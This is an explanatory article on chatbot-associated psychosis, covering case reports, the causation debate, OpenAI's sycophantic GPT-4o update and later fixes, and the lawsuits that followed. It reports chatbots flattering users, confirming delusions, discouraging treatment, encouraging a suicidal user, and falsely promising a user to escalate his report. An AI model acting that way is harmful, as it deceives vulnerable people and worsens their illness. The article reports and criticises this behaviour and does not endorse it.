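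Even if the estimate of 560,000 were exactly right, we would need to know how many of those people would have been ill anyway. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the population, more than two and a half million of them would have it, before counting anyone with bipolar disorder. Not all of them would be acutely ill in a given week, but some would presumably talk to the chatbot about their delusions. The estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill, but it is a good reason to care how ChatGPT replies to psychotic people, because it evidently talks to a lot of them.

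### Patients whose doctors wrote up the case

Case reports cover very few people, but they include what Futurism's stories mostly lacked: a medical history, an examination and sometimes the chat itself.

Joseph Pierre, who had commented on Futurism's cases, published a case from his own hospital in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). The patient was a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. After going 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself. At first it warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She pressed it over another sleepless night, telling it to use "magical realism energy", and it started talking about digital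 resurrection. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where she stayed for seven days. The paper does not state whether she was admitted involuntarily.

The woman's outpatient psychiatrist later stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant for ADHD. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she became psychotic again and went back to hospital for three days. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. So the lack of sleep, the stimulant and her own tendency towards magical thinking may have been enough to make her ill. But someone who has just had one episode may relapse more easily, so the second episode doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to the first. Pierre and colleagues read the logs and concluded that it had helped to form the original delusions.

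In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard (2026) describe a case with fewer other possible causes. A man in his twenties used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks, at first for his master's thesis and then for advice about himself. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but the staff then gave him benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, against his will. Seven months after leaving, he was well and working full time.

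Of the published reports, this one comes about as close as any to describing a case where the chatbot was a catalyst. Still, the twenties are a common age for a first manic episode, and people finishing a thesis are often under stress. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It gives that idea a little support, but one patient's case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

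The third case centers on involuntary commitment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken a large dose of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept a total of about five hours and talked at length with GPT-4o, which told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". He went willingly when his partner and a friend took him to an emergency department in England, but he refused an antipsychotic there, citing the chatbot's advice. The doctors thought he might come to harm or accidentally hurt someone, and that he was too unwell to consent to admission. They detained him under Section 2 of the Mental Health Act, which allows compulsory admission for up to 28 days. He improved over two weeks, and they lifted the detention.

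Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause, and they are probably right. But the transcript suggests that a chatbot could also contribute to a commitment once someone is ill, whatever caused the illness. When the man asked what mania was, ChatGPT told him that it usually involves a loss of insight, and then praised him for "checking in, wanting care". A patient who hears that his doctors have mistaken an awakening for an illness is less likely to accept treatment, so doctors are more likely to have to impose it.

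### The argument about cause

Østergaard raised the possibility in 2023, when there were no verified cases. In an editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin, as PsyPost recounts, he argued that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this "cognitive dissonance" could set off psychosis in people prone to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed their ideas. One of his invented examples was a person who believed they had devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet, and Futurism's first article described a man with much the same belief. The prediction deserves some credit, but people had delusions of saving the world long before chatbots, and the content of delusions has always followed new technology. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard was quite certain that the link was causal but insisted that researchers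 still had to test it.

Many other clinicians think they are seeing a real phenomenon. Morrin, Østergaard and colleagues write in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that many have watched a minority of users drift into delusions over days or weeks. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experiences with patients' chatbot use, and most of those experiences were negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, one in three mental health professionals had already come across "AI psychosis". But that survey had only 97 responses, and members of a digital psychiatry society are especially likely to look for it.

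John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news. "But the wave never came," according to Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*. He helped write the classification that the Vanderbilt researchers used, and he considers true catalyst cases very rare. He also warns that press reports may leave out details such as a family history of schizophrenia.

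These observations conflict less than they seem to. If 1 in 7,700 patients is affected, a psychiatrist who sees 500 typical mental health patients has about a 6% chance of meeting one. At ten times that rate, the psychiatrist would still have about an even chance of meeting none. A psychosis specialist should see more cases, but not a large number. Torous's experience is therefore good evidence against an epidemic, but only weak evidence that the condition doesn't exist. A hundred clinicians describing cases is also consistent with a rare condition, given how many practise in the United States.

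It is harder to tell whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, who helped write Pierre's case report, told UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that heavy chatbot use might be a symptom. He compared it to the behavior of a patient who takes a lot of showers when manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages about a "mission" and was taking an antipsychotic when he started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

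Heavy chatbot use can start as a symptom and still cause harm. Sarma allows that a chatbot might worsen an episode or bring it on sooner, and Torous thinks chatbots more commonly amplify delusions than start them. Østergaard's hypothesis also concerned people prone to psychosis. They disagree mainly about how often this happens and how confident to be. The evidence for amplification is fairly good. Chatbots have agreed with delusions in chat logs, doctors have seen patients get worse while using them, and there is a plausible mechanism. The evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well consists of a few case reports and three patients in Tennessee, each with other possible explanations.

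Sarma and his colleagues plan to collect patients' chat logs and compare them with medical records. The comparison could show whether symptoms usually appear before or after heavy chatbot use, which neither the Vanderbilt notes nor the Human Line Project's form recorded reliably. It still couldn't show what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot.

### What to call it

The popular name "AI psychosis" sounds like psychosis that AI has caused, so Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Au Yeung and colleagues use the same term, but note that other researchers have proposed "AI-associated delusions" because the reported cases seldom involve hallucinations or disordered speech. That last term describes many of Futurism's cases better, but it fits the manic ones less well, since someone who hasn't slept for days and can't stop talking has symptoms beyond false beliefs.

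Au Yeung and colleagues also ask whether the condition should become a separate diagnosis. A recognised name would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and let researchers in different hospitals count the same thing. It might also help regulators track harm, much as they track the side effects of drugs. But psychiatrists could end up treating a collection of anecdotes as an established disease. They can already diagnose mania or a brief psychotic disorder and record chatbot use as something that triggered or prolonged it. A label about psychosis might also draw attention away from people whom chatbots harm in other ways.

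For now the case for waiting to name the condition seems stronger, because experts don't agree on what the name would cover. Torous told Harvard that catalyst cases would be the "truest form" of AI psychosis, but the Vanderbilt group of 28 is mostly amplifier cases and includes six in which the chatbot was the object of the delusion. Torous's example of an object case is a person developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says that person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot.

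## What did OpenAI say and do, and what followed in the courts?

OpenAI had some warning about three months before Futurism's first article. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

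When the emails arrived, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Nobody was searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so the company knew strange conversations were happening but not how many.

The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published research on ChatGPT and its users' wellbeing, based on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because people who are already lonely use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and nothing came of the suggestion for months.

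Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had worried about vulnerable users since 2020. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." But her tests had covered questions about suicide and eating disorders, so her remark is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI foresaw delusions.

### The April update

In April 2025 OpenAI ran A/B tests of several candidate updates to GPT-4o with small groups of users. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway on 25 April. Users mocked its flattery, and three days later the company began to withdraw it.

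In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also admitted that its release process had no test for sycophancy, and that launching the HH update because users liked it "was the wrong call".

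OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. That is hard to reconcile with the existence of a Slack channel about sycophancy. Perhaps the testers complained about "tone" in the formal review and said "sycophancy" among themselves. Either way, the people responsible for judging ChatGPT's manner had objected, and managers chose to follow the user data.

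Withdrawing HH did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had just described as too sycophantic. HH, the update that OpenAI apologised for, was available for less than a week. The man in Futurism's second article who thought he had broken mathematics had been talking to ChatGPT for about twelve weeks, so HH is a poor explanation for cases like his.

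### What the companies told Futurism

For her first article, Harrison Dupré sent OpenAI details of the conversations she had seen. She asked whether the company knew that people were having breakdowns while talking to ChatGPT, whether it had changed the chatbot's responses, and whether it would keep letting people use ChatGPT as a therapist. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied with a short statement that ChatGPT was designed to be "factual, neutral, and safety-minded" and that the company was still improving its safeguards. The statement answered none of her questions directly. After the March emails, OpenAI could at least have said that it was looking into such reports. One mother told Futurism that she had tried to contact the company through the app about her son's crisis and heard nothing back.

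OpenAI gave a fuller statement for the second article. It said it was seeing "more signs that people are forming connections or bonds with ChatGPT" and wanted to reduce the ways the chatbot "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". This comes close to admitting that ChatGPT can make delusions worse, but it covers only "existing" behavior, not delusions that ChatGPT might start. The company had also hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist to study its products' effects on mental health.

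OpenAI pointed Futurism to remarks that Altman had made at a New York Times event that week. Altman said that when conversations went down "a sort of rabbit hole", OpenAI tried to "cut them off" or get the user to see things another way. The screenshots that relatives had given Futurism showed ChatGPT doing the opposite. Altman may have been describing what OpenAI intended, but he gave no figures on how often these efforts worked.

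Harrison Dupré also asked OpenAI what people should do if a loved one had a breakdown after using ChatGPT. The company had no response. It could at least have advised calling a doctor or, in an emergency, an ambulance.

Microsoft said in a one-sentence statement about Copilot that it was researching, monitoring and adding controls to "strengthen our safety filters and mitigate misuse of the system". "Misuse" is an odd word for the case in the article, because a man with schizophrenia had treated Copilot as a companion, and Microsoft marketed it as an "AI companion".

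### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its first measures aimed at the problem on 4 August 2025. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called this rare. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, as the safety researchers had proposed months earlier. Later that month GPT-5, which flattered users less, became the default model.

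On 26 August, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It also gave an example similar to the cases Futurism had reported, in which someone who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might take this for play and subtly reinforce it by exploring the idea. The company promised an update that would bring such a person back to reality. In September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply.

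The update came on 3 October. OpenAI claimed that it had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. A response is "undesired" if it does not fully follow the company's own guidelines. The 80% concerns emotional reliance on the chatbot. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI gave three results:

| How OpenAI measured it | Older model | Result for the October version |
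| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate from ordinary ChatGPT use | GPT-5 from August | 65% fewer undesired responses |
| Automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August | 92% of responses acceptable, up from 27% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 responses to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired responses |

The jump from 27% to 92% is the least informative result. OpenAI built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly and almost any replacement would have scored somewhat higher.

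The clinicians found the smallest improvement, and their result is more believable. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further cut of 65% would leave about a quarter of GPT-4o's rate, a total reduction of around 74%. The clinicians found little more than half of that. The difference could be due to the deliberately hard conversations they reviewed or to a stricter standard for a good response. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert judgment is an imprecise measure here.

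Outsiders have confirmed that ChatGPT improved, but not by how much. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. One of the psychiatrists, Nina Vasan, had criticised ChatGPT's responses in Futurism's first article. She now praised GPT-5's advice as specific to the user's symptoms, but said it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. The MIT group that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises. In the JAMA Psychiatry study, clinicians found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they tested the August version, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claims about the October version. GPT-5.4 later did far better than GPT-4o in DelusionEval.

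OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then quickly restored it for paying customers who missed its warmth. In October 2025, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a further reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*: officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. For about six months, paying customers could still choose a model that OpenAI had publicly admitted was missing signs of delusion. Developers kept access to it even after that.

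OpenAI has since added psychosis and mania to the standard safety tests for new models. In May 2026 it also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. This is a sensible use of memory, which had carried delusions from one chat to the next in some of Futurism's cases. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) limits the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT would probably not create a summary for a user who says he has awakened a sentient AI but shows no sign of wanting to harm himself or anyone else.

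Detecting a spiral also does little good if nobody acts on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read over a million words of chats between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation inside the company. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

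### The lawsuits

Plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center, they alleged that the company's chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and had contributed to severe mental health crises, including deaths by suicide.

John Jacquez's suit is closer to the cases in Futurism's second article. Jacquez, a 34-year-old man from the San Francisco Bay Area, has schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania. He had been hospitalized three times before he used ChatGPT, but he said he had been stable since 2019. In *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years…*, Harrison Dupré reported his allegation that he was hospitalized in September 2024 after ChatGPT praised a "mathematical cosmology" his family had doubted. He kept using it, and in April 2025 it allegedly declared it was a spiritual being called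 Amari whom he had brought to life. According to his allegations, he then stopped sleeping, threatened suicide and burned himself. His family involved the police, and he spent about four weeks in inpatient and intensive outpatient care.

Jacquez's lawyers argue that GPT-4o was inherently dangerous and defective, and that OpenAI should have warned people about foreseeable psychological harm. OpenAI could reply that he had a serious illness that might have returned anyway, and by his own account he was already psychotic when "Amari" appeared. But he said that in earlier episodes he had noticed the delusions himself and sought treatment. The transcripts are stronger evidence for his case. In May 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had seen the Virgin Mary while in hospital and deprived of sleep, and it replied that the vision "was not hallucination — it was revelation." He began to doubt his beliefs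 in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and responded differently.

Jacquez also said that he would never have touched ChatGPT if he had seen a warning. Hindsight may have shaped that claim, since he had used the chatbot for a long time without trouble and kept using it after his first stay in hospital.

In July 2026 Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and Altman for damages and a court order requiring better safeguards (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*). His lawyers allege that during a manic episode in 2025, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ, posed as God and did not direct him to a doctor or crisis line when he called for help. Lines attempted suicide, and paramedics revived him. His lawyers allege that a few days later ChatGPT asked whether he wanted to "go dark for real this time". They call the complaint the first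 to focus on OpenAI's impact on disabled people. They also say Lines had told ChatGPT his diagnosis and medication, and accuse OpenAI of using those details to draw him in further. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that its system had no sign of his vulnerability.

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them "AI-induced psychosis". That term assumes that ChatGPT caused their psychosis, which they have to prove.

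California law requires these plaintiffs to show that a defective product was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. A company can also owe damages for making an existing illness worse. The medical evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing illness is much stronger than the evidence that they can cause psychosis in a healthy person, so Jacquez and Lines may find causation easier to argue than someone with no psychiatric history would. They would still have to show how much of the harm came from ChatGPT.

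OpenAI did not immediately respond to Harrison Dupré about Jacquez's suit. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company promised to treat all such cases with care and asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. This is a fair point about any lawsuit, since plaintiffs choose which messages to quote, much as relatives chose which screenshots to send to Futurism. But in court OpenAI can produce the rest of the conversation and request medical records.

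In February 2026 a California judge brought 13 of the suits together so that one court could manage them. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They concern suicides and at least one killing as well as delusions. Whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible was still an open question on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

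State governments have acted too. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies from chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples include encouraging paranoia and delusions and giving bad tax advice, and they also complain about children's data. A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT made a particular person ill, the hardest part of Jacquez's case.

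### Did the pursuit of engagement cause the harm?

Many of OpenAI's critics think the company had a financial reason to let this happen. Futurism's first article called people who message ChatGPT compulsively during a crisis "the perfect customer". Vasan told Harrison Dupré, "The incentive is to keep you online." The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told the New York Times, in an interview quoted by Longreads (2025), that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user."

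OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But in the same post, it says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That measure doesn't distinguish someone who returns every day to discuss a delusional mission to save the world from someone who returns to learn Spanish.

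The release of HH is the best evidence for the critics. OpenAI picked a version that people returned to more often, over the objections of its own specialists. But it withdrew HH within days and then made GPT-5 less flattering, although many users disliked the change, so engagement was not its only concern. Pressure to increase use returned in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company was giving users a choice of friendlier personalities.

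Someone who writes to ChatGPT all night is probably not "the perfect customer" financially, because on a fixed monthly subscription they cost more to serve than someone who asks two questions a day, and pay the same. The incentive to flatter more likely comes from ordinary users. If a slightly more flattering version brings millions of them back a little more often, it does better in testing, and people prone to delusions get that version too. This can happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting users to become ill. The eight states accuse the company of using sycophancy to manipulate users and make them dependent, but what its employees told the Times fits negligence better than a deliberate plan.
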